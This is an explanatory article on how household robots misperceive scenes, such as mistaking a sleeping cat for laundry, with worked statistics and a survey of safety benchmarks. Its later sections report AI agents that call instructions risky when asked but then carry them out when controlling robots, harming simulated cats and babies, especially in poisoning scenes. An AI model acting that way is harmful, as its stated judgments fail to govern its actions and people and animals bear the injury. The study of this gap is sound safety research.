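# Perception errors and unexplained actions in domestic robots that harm people or animals

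## How a household robot turns what it senses into action

A domestic robot, or household robot, is a machine that senses a home and moves or handles things in it with some independence. It acts on its software's interpretation of sensor data, which can be wrong. A perception error is a mistake or omission in the description of the scene that the robot uses to make decisions. If the robot detects something but labels it incorrectly, the error is a misclassification. Some perception errors can lead the robot to injure a person or an animal, and it may be unable to accurately explain afterwards why it acted.

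Suppose an owner tells a robot to load the washing machine while the family's cat is asleep in a heap of clothes on the laundry-room floor. The robot labels the cat as laundry, lifts it along with a sweater, puts both in the drum, closes the door and starts the wash. The evidence below comes from tests, other thought experiments, philosophy and law. It includes no survey of reported accidents and no injury rate.

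### Which robots could do this

Most household robots on sale could not lift a cat. The familiar kinds are vacuum cleaners, floor washers and lawn mowers, which have no hands. In its *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted close to 20.1 million consumer service robots sold in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks. Sales of consumer robots rose a further 37% in 2025, according to a federation press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation reported in the same release that only about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold that year, for commercial and professional use. Most of their applications were specialised, and many needed a person to steer the robot remotely.

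Robots with arms are nonetheless on their way into homes, and laundry is one of the chores their makers advertise. The American company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only finished tasks counted. In *RoboColosseum*, an independent comparison, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose robot models 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks on a humanoid. No model completed any of the five, though on average they got between 13% and 23% of the way. The robots, models and tasks differed from Figure's, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a robot loading a washing machine unsupervised will often be working near the limit of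 its ability.

A robot that does chores has to be strong enough to move the things people move. The humanoid that 1X, a Norwegian company, sells for the home weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and can lift 154 pounds. Its arm payload is 18 pounds, which is more than the weight of a typical cat, at around ten pounds. The robot's hands can move at 8 metres per second. The company has also designed it to be gentle, with a soft polymer body, joints that cannot pinch and drives with little inertia. These features matter because, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), the severity of an injury depends on the whole contact between robot and body, including the properties of the tissue and how the robot's controller responds. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that the speed at which a robot may safely strike someone varies with the part of the body and rises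 with the area of contact. Both works concern human bodies, so their limits cannot be assumed to apply to a cat.

In the laundry case, though, the robot's own force hardly matters, because the drum would injure the cat however gently the robot lifted it. A household robot handles doors, stoves, knives and appliances, and it can cause harm through any of them without hitting or gripping a person or animal hard itself.

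### From camera to motor in a modular robot

A modular robot divides its work among separate programs. Its cameras, depth cameras, touch sensors and joint-position sensors produce raw readings. A perception program uses these to locate objects and, usually, label them. Another program keeps a record of the scene, such as where objects are and whether the washing machine is open. A planner proposes an action, and motion planning and control turn this into motor commands. The robot's movement changes the room, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), by Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, uses roughly this division to reason about information and action, but does not require each stage to be a separate module.

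A laboratory system for clearing clothes off a table illustrates the stages. In *The Teenager's Problem*, Adler, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) mounted cameras above a white work surface and used an industrial arm to carry garments from it to a basket. The system is given the background's colour or pattern in advance, so it first discards every pixel that matches and treats the rest as garment. A segmentation model then divides the remaining pixels into regions. The system records the scene as a short list of these regions, counting each as one garment.

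For each possible grasp the planner estimates the chance of picking up a given garment as

p = A / (A + b)

where A is the area of the garment under the gripper, in pixels, and b is a constant that the team set to 100. The planner then looks for the smallest number of grasps that will remove every garment with a probability of at least 0.7.

Adler and colleagues did not test their system with an animal on the table, but their method would count a cat as garment because it is not the colour of the background. If 900 pixels of the cat lay under the gripper, the estimate would be 900 / (900 + 100), or 0.9, the same as for a sweater of that size. The plan must clear every garment, so one that left the cat on the table would fail the planner's test. One of the team's alternative methods uses depth to grasp the highest point in the scene, so it would select a cat curled up on top of the heap.

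After each trip to the basket, the system takes a new image and compares the pixels around each remaining grasp point with those from the start of the cycle. If they differ too much, it skips the grasp. A cat that woke and moved would therefore cancel the grasp, at least until the next cycle segmented the scene again and counted the cat as a garment. If the cat stayed asleep, the robot would still try to grasp it. The system would be working as designed in both cases. Treating everything in the foreground as clothing is sensible on a table that holds only clothes, but in a home it can lead the robot to grasp a pet.

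To wash a whole load of laundry, a robot needs a planner that works at a higher level than single grasps. *UniPlan* (2026) reproduces plans from several such planners for a laundry job. In one, the robot moves to a couch, picks up a cloth, moves to the washing machine, opens it, puts the cloth inside, closes the door and turns the machine on. The word "cloth" in the plan is only a label supplied by the robot's perception system. If the labelled object is a cat, every later step is still correct in form. Another plan fails at its first move because it leaves out a closed door that blocks the way. A gap in the record of the scene can therefore cause harm, or it can stop the robot, which at least makes the gap noticeable.

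### Models that merge the stages

Many recent robots no longer separate these stages so clearly. A vision-language model (VLM) agent is a general model that reads images and text and controls a robot by calling movement commands. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that receive one image from a main camera and one from the robot's wrist, along with the outcome of their previous actions and the position of the gripper. They receive no list of objects and no coordinates. They respond with up to three commands, such as to pick at a chosen point in the image, to place, to move, or to refuse. The model handles perception, the record of the scene and planning, while ordinary control software still moves the arm.

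A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share: an encoder that converts images into numerical features, a language model that combines the features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the movement. Together they define π(a | o, l), the probability of an action a given the observations so far, o, and the instruction, l.

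Most VLAs learn by imitation. People perform tasks with the robot, usually by remote control, and training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log π(a | o, l) over the demonstrated actions. The sum grows when the model gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did, but it has no term for harm. If no demonstrator ever found a cat in the laundry, this training doesn't directly teach the model what to do with one. The model may still treat cats and sweaters differently, because its image encoder and language model learned from a vast number of captioned pictures before any robot training, but nobody can tell from the formula whether it will.

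A VLM agent can decline a task in words if its designers give it that option, but a VLA outputs only movement, so it can decline only by not acting, as Chang and colleagues point out. Many VLAs also produce a batch of movements from a single observation. This makes motion smoother, but if a cat stirs mid-batch, the model cannot adjust until its next observation.

There are still good reasons for the change. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grip it. Hand-written rules work badly for such material. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one network that connects every sensor to every motor, with a learned controller for balance and movement that replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of merged system, general AI agents and specialised VLAs, in 5,699 paired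 comparisons at 124 sites. They found the two about equally good, and neither reliable.

### Six links between a request and its result

A robot that labels the cat correctly can still harm it. Tsai and colleagues argue that six elements must stay connected throughout a task, and that a robot can succeed at one and fail at the next. Their example is a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. The table applies the six elements to the laundry example.

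| Link | In the laundry case |
|---|---|
| Task objective | Get the clothes into the washing machine |
| Intended safety requirement | Injure no person or animal |
| Implemented form | The rule, cost or learned behaviour that stands for this requirement inside the robot |
| Supporting evidence | Images and history: what is in the heap, what is in the drum |
| Chosen action | Each grasp, closing the door, starting the wash |
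| Physical outcome | What happens to the clothes and the cat |

Any of these can fail while the others work correctly. For example, the robot has the wrong objective if the owner asks it to load the machine and it takes this as a request to load and run it. This may do no harm, but an owner who meant to check the drum before starting the machine can no longer do so.

The safety requirement can be too narrow from the start. If the designers had only people in mind, a robot could correctly identify a cat inside the drum, find no person there, and close the door. The robot's objective would not prevent this, since getting the clothes into the drum counts as success whether or not a cat is in there too. Tsai and colleagues note that ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots, also covers domestic animals where they are relevant, so designers have no excuse for overlooking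 them.

Engineers can also start with a sound requirement and write a rule that fails to capture it. For example, they might try to prevent harm to pets with a rule that keeps the robot's arm at a distance from animals. If a cat is lying on one sleeve of a sweater, the robot can follow that rule by gripping the other sleeve, but still drag the cat when it pulls. Tsai and colleagues make the same point with a lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can avoid the pitcher and still drag it off the table by moving the lamp. A VLA may have no written rule to inspect, only behaviour that training was supposed to instil.

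A robot can act on bad evidence because it mistakes a cat for laundry or because it relies on an image that is out of date. For example, a robot doing laundry may check that the drum is empty, then go to fetch the second armful. If a cat climbs in while the robot is away, the earlier check was accurate but no longer shows that the door is safe to close.

A robot can choose badly even with good evidence. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, whether closing a microwave with a cat in the path of the door would be risky, and it answered yes. When the same model controlled a simulated robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat but closed the door and hit the cat. The model could recognise the danger and had the option to decline.

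The last step is the movement itself. If the robot detects the cat halfway to the machine, it is right to stop, but whether the stop is safe depends on the load. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A cat in a bundle of clothes is harder to model than water, and it may wake up and move.

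The six links are a way to analyze an accident and aren't based on measurements of how accidents happen. The household cases from Tsai and colleagues are also hypothetical. The links still help to separate luck from safety. If the cat wakes as the gripper closes and runs off, nobody is hurt, even though the robot mislabeled the cat and was wrong to grasp it. A robot could make such errors for a long time without injuring anyone in the household.

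### Error, fault and explanation

"What went wrong?" is too vague a question about the cat because it can mean what the robot got wrong, whether any person did wrong, or whether anyone can explain the robot's action. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

If the designers forgot about animals, the robot may have done exactly what they built it to do, and they are at fault. But if a careful maker tested its robot on thousands of heaps with animals in them, and the robot still mistook a grey cat in poor light for a sweater, the robot made an error and it is much less clear that anyone did wrong.

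How well a robot's action can be explained is independent of both. With a system like that of Adler and colleagues, an engineer who had kept the data could open the list of segments and find the cat listed among the garments. That would explain why the robot grasped it, whoever was to blame. If a VLA put the same cat in the drum, the engineer would have images and motor commands but no such list. A VLM agent can give an explanation in words, but in the set-up of Chang and colleagues it writes this short explanation after choosing its actions, so a sensible-sounding reason might have had no part in the choice.

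## How robot perception fails

A robot's description of a room can be wrong in several ways. The robot may mislabel a cat as laundry or have no record of the cat. It may also get the condition of an appliance wrong, overlook a link between two objects, or rely on a description that was true ten minutes ago. Distinguishing these errors is useful because a fix for one often does nothing for another.

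### Five kinds of perception error

In a missed detection, the robot has no record of something that is there. If a black cat is asleep at the back of a dark laundry drum, the robot may record the drum as empty and push clothes in on top of the cat. If the robot detects the cat but misclassifies it, a later reading, such as an unexpected weight in the gripper, can correct the label. A robot with no record of the cat will plan as though the space were free. Sometimes the two errors are hard to distinguish. If the robot treats a cat and the sweater beneath it as one region and labels it a sweater, an engineer could call the mistake a missed detection or a misclassification.

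*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 visual tasks according to their cause. The two largest single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often models fail.

A robot can also identify an object correctly but get its state wrong. For example, it might recognise a stove but mistake a lit burner for one that is off, and set a plastic bowl on it. An object's state also includes its contents. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot near electronics should move a cup of water differently from an empty cup.

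*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tested how well eight vision-language models recognize small changes in an object's state. It used 404 pairs of frames from first-person video, showing changes such as a slightly opened door becoming fully open. For each pair, a model had to choose the right description for each image, choose the right image for each description, and pick the change that had occurred from four options. It passed only if all five answers were right, which would happen about 1.6% of the time by guessing (0.5⁴ × 0.25). Most of the models with downloadable weights did no better than that, even though many scored well on the three tasks separately. The models date from the time of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the gap between the separate and combined scores is a warning that a robot may answer one question about a stove correctly and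 the next inconsistently.

A missed relation is harder to notice, because the robot can identify every object on its list correctly. In the example of the lamp and the pitcher, the robot may have located both exactly but have no record that the cord joins them. It needs a record of what else will move when it moves an object, so adding more names to its vocabulary wouldn't help.

Finally, a robot's information can go out of date. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, stops halfway through rinsing it, and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't tell by looking whether paint remains, and a log entry of "cleaned" may record only that the robot started the job. How long an observation stays reliable depends on what can change. A robot that has seen that a drum is empty can rely on that observation for hours if the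 door is shut, but only for moments if the door is open and there is a cat in the room.

### Failures outside perception

Sensor faults can also cause perception errors. A camera may stop working, a lens may get dirty, or a knock may shift a depth camera so that every distance is slightly off. A robot can often detect that a camera has stopped sending images, or that two sensors give different positions for the floor. The errors described above are harder to detect because they can occur when all the hardware works. If a camera takes a sharp picture of a cat and the software labels it a sweater, the hardware registers no fault.

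A robot can also describe the scene correctly and then decide badly. If the robot in the lamp example has recorded that the cord is around the handle and pulls anyway, Tsai and colleagues place the failure later, in predicting the movement's effect, turning that prediction into a limit on what the robot may do, or enforcing that limit.

The share of failures that come from perception depends heavily on the test. Tsai and colleagues describe trials of CORE, a system that infers rules from a robot's camera images and marks off areas the robot must not enter. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to respect a correct boundary. Chang and colleagues attributed only 8.7% of 1,224 harmful episodes in their simulated homes to perception. However, they counted only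 cases in which the agent mentioned the victim or hazard and got it wrong, so the figure excludes anything the agent never noticed.

### When the scene hides the evidence

Some perception errors happen because the information never reaches the software, most simply when one thing covers another. If only a cat's tail sticks out from under a towel, the detector has to classify a narrow strip that could equally be a belt. If nothing sticks out, the image is the same with or without the cat. A program that uses only that image must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them however well it was trained. The robot can tell the two cases apart only by getting more information, for example by lifting the towel, weighing the heap or detecting body heat.

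Poor light degrades the evidence more gradually. Each pixel of a camera in effect counts the light particles that reach it, and that count varies at random by about the square root of its average. In an invented example, a patch of grey sweater in good light yields 10,000 counts and a patch of grey cat 9,500. The random variation is about 100, so the difference of 500 stands out. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are about 100 and 95, and the random variation of about 10 hides the difference of 5. Software can average many pixels to recover some of the contrast, but this blurs the fine texture that distinguishes fur from wool. A longer exposure collects more light but smears anything that moves, including the whole scene if the camera is on a moving arm.

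Transparent and reflective surfaces can produce readings that look good but are wrong. Many depth cameras send out infrared light and calculate distances from the light that returns. Clear glass lets much of the light through, so the camera may measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass. Polished metal reflects the light away from the camera, which leaves holes in the depth image, or onto a second surface, which makes objects appear where there are none. Very dark fabric or fur may return too little light to measure. A robot may therefore have trouble detecting a black cat in a front-loading washing machine, which has a glass door and a shiny steel drum.

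### When the model misses what the image contains

In other cases, the evidence is in the image but the software fails to use it, sometimes just because an animal is in an unfamiliar pose. A detector learns which visual features tend to go with the label "cat". If most of its training pictures show upright cats with visible faces, it will learn to rely on ears, eyes and legs. A sleeping cat seen from above may show none of these, and the detector can confuse its soft, rounded, furry shape with part of a laundry heap.

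Perception can also fail when a familiar object appears in an unusual place. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a conflict between evidence from the part of the image that contains the object and evidence from its surroundings. When the evidence from the object is weak, the surroundings tend to determine the model's answer. The model may then overlook a train in an office or report a nonexistent ball on a baseball field.

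Relying on context is usually sensible, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one laundry heap in 200 contains a cat, and a furry patch in the image is 20 times as likely if a cat is there as if it isn't. Seeing a furry patch then raises the odds of a cat from 1:199 to 20:199, a probability of about 9%. A program that always reports the more likely answer will report laundry, and it will be right about ten times in eleven. This minimises the number of mistakes, but every mistake is a missed cat, which is the harmful kind.

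Li and colleagues measured the effect of context with 50 yes-or-no questions about photographs. The first questions were about objects that suited the scene, such as a bat on a baseball field. The team then used the same photographs but asked about different objects, such as a vehicle on the baseball field or a sheep in a farm scene that contained only a cow. They scored four models by F1, which combines how many of a model's answers of a given type are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Guessing would score about 50 out of 100 on a balanced set like this one. The models scored between 96 and 100 on the first set and between about 58 and 61 on the second.

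The team concluded that low-level visual difficulty could not have caused the drop, because the images were the same. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the object being asked about had changed, and an out-of-place vehicle may be smaller or less visible than the bat. Their larger test, of 2,000 questions on 1,000 photographs, has the same weakness, since its questions are deliberately about objects that take up less of the picture than most. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on it, and two programs built specifically to detect objects scored about 72. GPT-5 answered yes to 42% of the questions, although yes was correct for half of them, so it overlooked objects more often than it invented them. These models date from 2025, and their scores should not be applied to current ones, but a cat in the washing fits the pattern closely because it is small, partly covered and out of place.

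Models also have difficulty with things that blend into their background. *HueManity* (2025) describes a test in which nine models had to read letters and digits hidden in patterns of coloured dots, like the plates used to test for colour blindness. They did far worse than people, and far worse than ResNet50, a much smaller and older kind of image network that the researchers had trained for the task. ResNet50's results show that software could extract the information from the images. A grey cat on a grey blanket poses a similar problem of separating a shape from a background of nearly the same colour.

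*Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) suggests that large models miss some visual information because of the image encoder, the part that converts images into numbers. On visual tasks that people find trivial, neither worked examples nor further training of the language component improved the models tested, but further training of the encoder quickly did. Li, Yin and colleagues explain in their survey of VLA safety that developers usually leave the encoder fixed, or adjust it only lightly, when they train a model to control a robot. This preserves what the encoder has already learned. But if the encoder fails to pick up certain visual information, training the rest of the model on robot demonstrations will probably not correct the problem, and a single resulting error can spread through a long sequence of a household robot's actions.

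The demonstrations also have gaps. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that developers mostly collect and release recordings of experts succeeding at a task, so failures and rare dangers are largely absent. These are hard to add because recording a dangerous situation may mean creating one, for example by letting a robot make mistakes with a live cat. Sinha and colleagues suggest web images and videos of people as a partial substitute, but these show different bodies from the robot's and bring privacy problems and biases.

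Training on targeted data, where it exists, can improve a model's perception. Ukai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on some of their 13 million descriptions of object states and state changes, and it then performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li, Ling and colleagues improved another model's recognition of out-of-place objects with only 600 examples. In both cases the researchers knew which weakness to train against, whereas a maker of household robots has to guess which of the many unusual things in people's homes will matter.

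### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), is the best recent evidence on how reliably models perceive simple things. It measures how often leading models fail at tasks most people find easy. In one task, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

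The team collected elementary errors that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising if a leading model got it wrong. At least one of five models also had to have answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. The final test has 544 questions, 316 of which include an image, grouped into 136 families. Each family has an original and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

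Kelly and colleagues then scored 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Given several tries, all five could solve every family at least once. But when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all four variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best models therefore sometimes fail at tasks they are able to do.

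Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged position, direction or path and 23% to miscounted objects. Both kinds of error would matter in a laundry room, where a robot has to know whether a paw is inside the door frame and whether both cats that went in have come out. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less on visual questions than on text questions. This would be expected if the error occurs when the model converts the image into numbers, because further reasoning can use only those numbers.

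The team picked questions that some model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions chosen at random. But the selection doesn't seem to explain the whole weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, also showed consistent weaknesses in current models.

If a model miscounts mugs in a clear, still photograph with no time pressure, a robot controlled by that model starts with the same weakness. Consistency also matters for robots, because they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly. Rojas notes that small error rates can add up to failure on most tasks with many steps. If a robot were right 97% of the time at each step, and its errors were independent, its chance of completing 23 steps without an error would be 0.97²³, or just under half.

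But the percentages can't be used as error rates for a robot. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions and answers and left out models that act with tools. The exam can't score a VLA, because a VLA doesn't give answers. A robot may do better than the exam suggests, because it can move its camera, compare successive images and use touch. It may do worse if it has a dim image from a moving wrist camera and a fraction of a second to respond. A question also directs the model's attention, since asking how many cats are in a picture tells the model to look for cats. An instruction to load the washing machine doesn't.

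### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A robot that makes a perception error could still be safe if it had a reliable sign that it might be wrong. Most detectors give each label a score between 0 and 1, and engineers often treat the score as the probability that the label is correct. This is justified only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores.

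To measure this, an engineer groups a detector's answers by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were right. One common summary is

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² )

where N is the number of answers, nᵢ is the number in group i, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 objects "laundry" with a score of about 0.99, and 940 of them are laundry. The calibration error for that group is 0.05. It sounds small, but the robot expected ten mistakes and made sixty.

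Many classifiers can give a wrong label a high score when the right one is missing from their list, because the scores only compare the listed labels. These classifiers compute a raw number for each label, raise e to the power of each number, and divide each result by the total so that the scores add up to 1. In an invented example, a classifier has only the labels "sweater", "towel" and "sock", and an image of a cat produces raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0. The score for "sweater" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.94, which means only that the cat resembles a sweater more than it resembles a towel or a sock. If the list also included "cat", with a raw number of 3.5, the same image would score 0.60 for "sweater" and 0.36 for "cat".

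A score may also measure something other than what matters. In the table-clearing system that Adler and colleagues built, the score of 0.9 for a cat under the gripper estimated how likely the grasp was to succeed, not how likely the object was to be a garment.

Training can also encourage overconfidence. Li, Ling and colleagues draw on a theory that models learn to guess because the usual scoring gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces figures that Scale AI published in February 2026 for a test of expert academic knowledge. The three most accurate models in its table got between 32% and 46% of the questions right and had calibration errors between 46% and 50%. These figures show that even a leading model's confidence can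 be a poor guide to whether it is right. They don't indicate how confident a robot would be in identifying a heap of clothes, because the questions were chosen to be extremely hard and newer models have since come out.

A detector can be well calibrated on average and still give badly wrong scores in rare, dangerous cases. Nearly all laundry heaps contain no cat, so the average depends almost entirely on ordinary laundry. The detector's scores could be accurate for ordinary laundry but far too high for grey cats in dim rooms, and the overall calibration error would hardly change.

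Engineers have to turn a detector's scores into decisions, usually by setting a threshold. If the robot reports a cat whenever the score for "cat" exceeds 0.25, it will miss fewer cats than with a threshold of 0.5 but raise more false alarms. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if the detector scores every cat higher than everything else.

### Rare errors over many loads

Suppose a maker has chosen a threshold and sold its robots. The following figures are invented. One load in 200 hides a cat. The detector misses 2% of the cats and raises a false alarm on 5% of the loads without one. Over a million loads, the results would be:

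| | Robot reports a cat | Robot reports no cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the load | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| No cat in the load | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 54,650 | 945,350 | 1,000,000 |

When the robot reports no cat, the chance that one is there anyway is 100 / 945,350, or about 1 in 9,450, compared with 1 in 200 before the check. The detector makes each load far safer, but it still misses 100 cats in the million loads. An owner who runs five loads a week would go about 38 years, on average, between missed cats, and most owners would never experience one. But if 100,000 households used the robot at that rate, it would miss about 2,600 cats every year. Some would wake up and run off, but the robot could still injure a large number of animals while seeming almost perfect to each owner.

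Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector in the table is right on 95% of loads, but one that always reported "no cat" would be right on 99.5% and miss all 5,000 cats. False alarms also matter, because only about one alarm in eleven would involve a real cat. An owner who finds no cat ten times in a row may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

The average miss rate also applies to every cat only if all cats are equally hard to detect, which is unlikely. A miss rate of 2% could consist of 1% for most cats and 21% for one cat in twenty, perhaps grey cats that sleep on grey blankets. Those cats would account for more than half of the misses, and each would face about ten times the advertised risk. A second image from the same place would probably miss many of the same cats, so checking twice would help less than one might hope.

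Establishing a miss rate of 2% would also take a lot of testing. If a maker tried its detector on 150 hidden cats and it found every one, the maker could say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate was below about 2%. If one load of washing in 200 contained a cat, the maker would have to run about 30,000 loads to come across 150 cats by chance.

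## Tests of whether robots notice household dangers and avoid them

Detecting a cat helps only if the robot acts on the information. Several recent tests put a robot model in a dangerous household scene, give it an instruction and record what happens. One of the most thorough is LBJ-Bench, a set of simulated scenes that Chang and colleagues built in late 2026.

### How LBJ-Bench works

The team drew 57 candidate household hazards from British housing-safety guidance, an international guide to child safety in product standards, and home-insurance surveys. They removed those that a tabletop robot arm could not cause or the simulator could not show, and merged duplicates. This left 17 hazards in six categories: fire, heat contact, collisions and falls, electricity, poisoning, and damage to property.

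The team built 91 hazardous scenes from these. Those that put a living being at risk involve a baby, a kitten, a puppy or a human hand. Another 12 scenes are controls that involve the same kinds of action but no hazard, such as closing a microwave with nothing in the way. They test whether a model can do the tasks at all and whether it refuses without reason.

The instruction in each hazardous scene cannot be carried out safely, so the only safe response is to decline. After every step, a program checks whether the simulator's state meets a harm condition written for that scene, such as a tissue box resting on a burner that is on. If it ever does, the episode counts as harm, even if the robot stops afterwards. If the robot declines because of the danger, the episode counts as a safe refusal. All other episodes count as failures, which often happen because the robot could not find or grasp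 something. Three people watched 100 of the recorded episodes, and their majority verdict on whether harm had occurred matched the program's in 98.

Twelve VLM agents and eight VLAs attempted the scenes. The team also showed the VLM agents each scene and instruction without a robot to control, and asked whether following the instruction would pose a safety risk.

### Recognising a danger and acting anyway

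GPT-6 Astra hit a cat with a microwave door that it called risky to close, which illustrates the difference between the two settings. The model closed the door without trouble when nothing was in the way. In the scene with the cat, the door cannot be closed without hitting the cat, so the model's plan to avoid it could not have worked, and the only safe choice was to give up the task.

Ten of the twelve agents called more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused more than 70% when they controlled the robot. Across all twelve agents, 27.3% of episodes ended in a safe refusal, 35.3% in failure and 37.4% in harm. The table gives the percentages for six of the agents.

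| Agent | Called risky when asked | Refused | Failed | Caused harm | Safe scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 | 91.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

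Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm, but only because it could hardly do anything, as its low score on the safe scenes shows. Refusal was almost the only thing that kept a capable agent from causing harm. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 91% of the episodes it did not refuse. Of the refusals, 88% came before the arm had moved, which suggests that a robot may not stop when a danger appears mid-task, such as a cat climbing into a drum that was empty when the robot started loading it.

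The agents did worst when only the image showed the danger. In 34 scenes, the instruction is an ordinary request that doesn't suggest harm, such as "turn on the stove" or "load the washing machine". Agents refused 18.2% of these episodes and caused harm in 49.7%. In the 27 scenes whose original instruction states the harm, such as putting a knife on a baby, they refused 37.4% and caused harm in 25.2%. Most of the difference in harm must come from refusals, because the failure rates were fairly close, at 32.1% and 37.4%. Easier tasks could explain part of it, since turning on a stove takes less skill than placing a knife. Rewording the instructions to hide the dangerous object or to add an everyday reason changed the overall harm rate little.

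Poisoning scenes account for about 550 of the 1,224 harmful episodes in the whole test. In these 25 scenes, the robot has to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. Agents refused only 6.7% of the poisoning episodes and caused harm in 61.1%. GPT-6 Astra never caused harm in the heat-contact scenes but did so in 94.7% of the poisoning episodes. Without the poisoning scenes, its overall harm rate would be 18% instead of 39%. The three people who checked the scenes judged all of them dangerous, although a closed bottle near a kitten has not hurt anyone yet. Agents seem to be weakest where the injury would come later and from something other than the robot's own movement.

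### Whether the gap is real

The team asked the question about risk only for hazardous scenes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. A smaller experiment also included harmless instructions as a control. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, had GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm on three real household tasks, one of which was to put chocolate, which is toxic to cats, on a cat's food platter. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover asked the same model beforehand whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 and agreed to all 15 harmless versions. In this experiment, the model distinguished the dangerous requests from the safe ones but still attempted the dangerous ones.

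The model's notes while acting were almost entirely about grasping and moving. Only 3 of its 464 calls mentioned the harm. In one of them, the model set the condition that no cats be around, but then did not check. The software that ran the robot let the model stop only by using a command for goals that "cannot be achieved", which may have discouraged refusal. Grover did not test this by varying the software.

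RoboHarm tested for the same gap in more models. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object is a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot by choosing positions for its gripper. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. The similar rates suggest that the models don't comply only because they treat a simulation as a game. However, the test covered only five tasks, each with one wording.

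The gap doesn't appear in every model under every set-up. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. Each model received the same information about the hazard in six settings, ranging from a chat question to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the whole increase. The two OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

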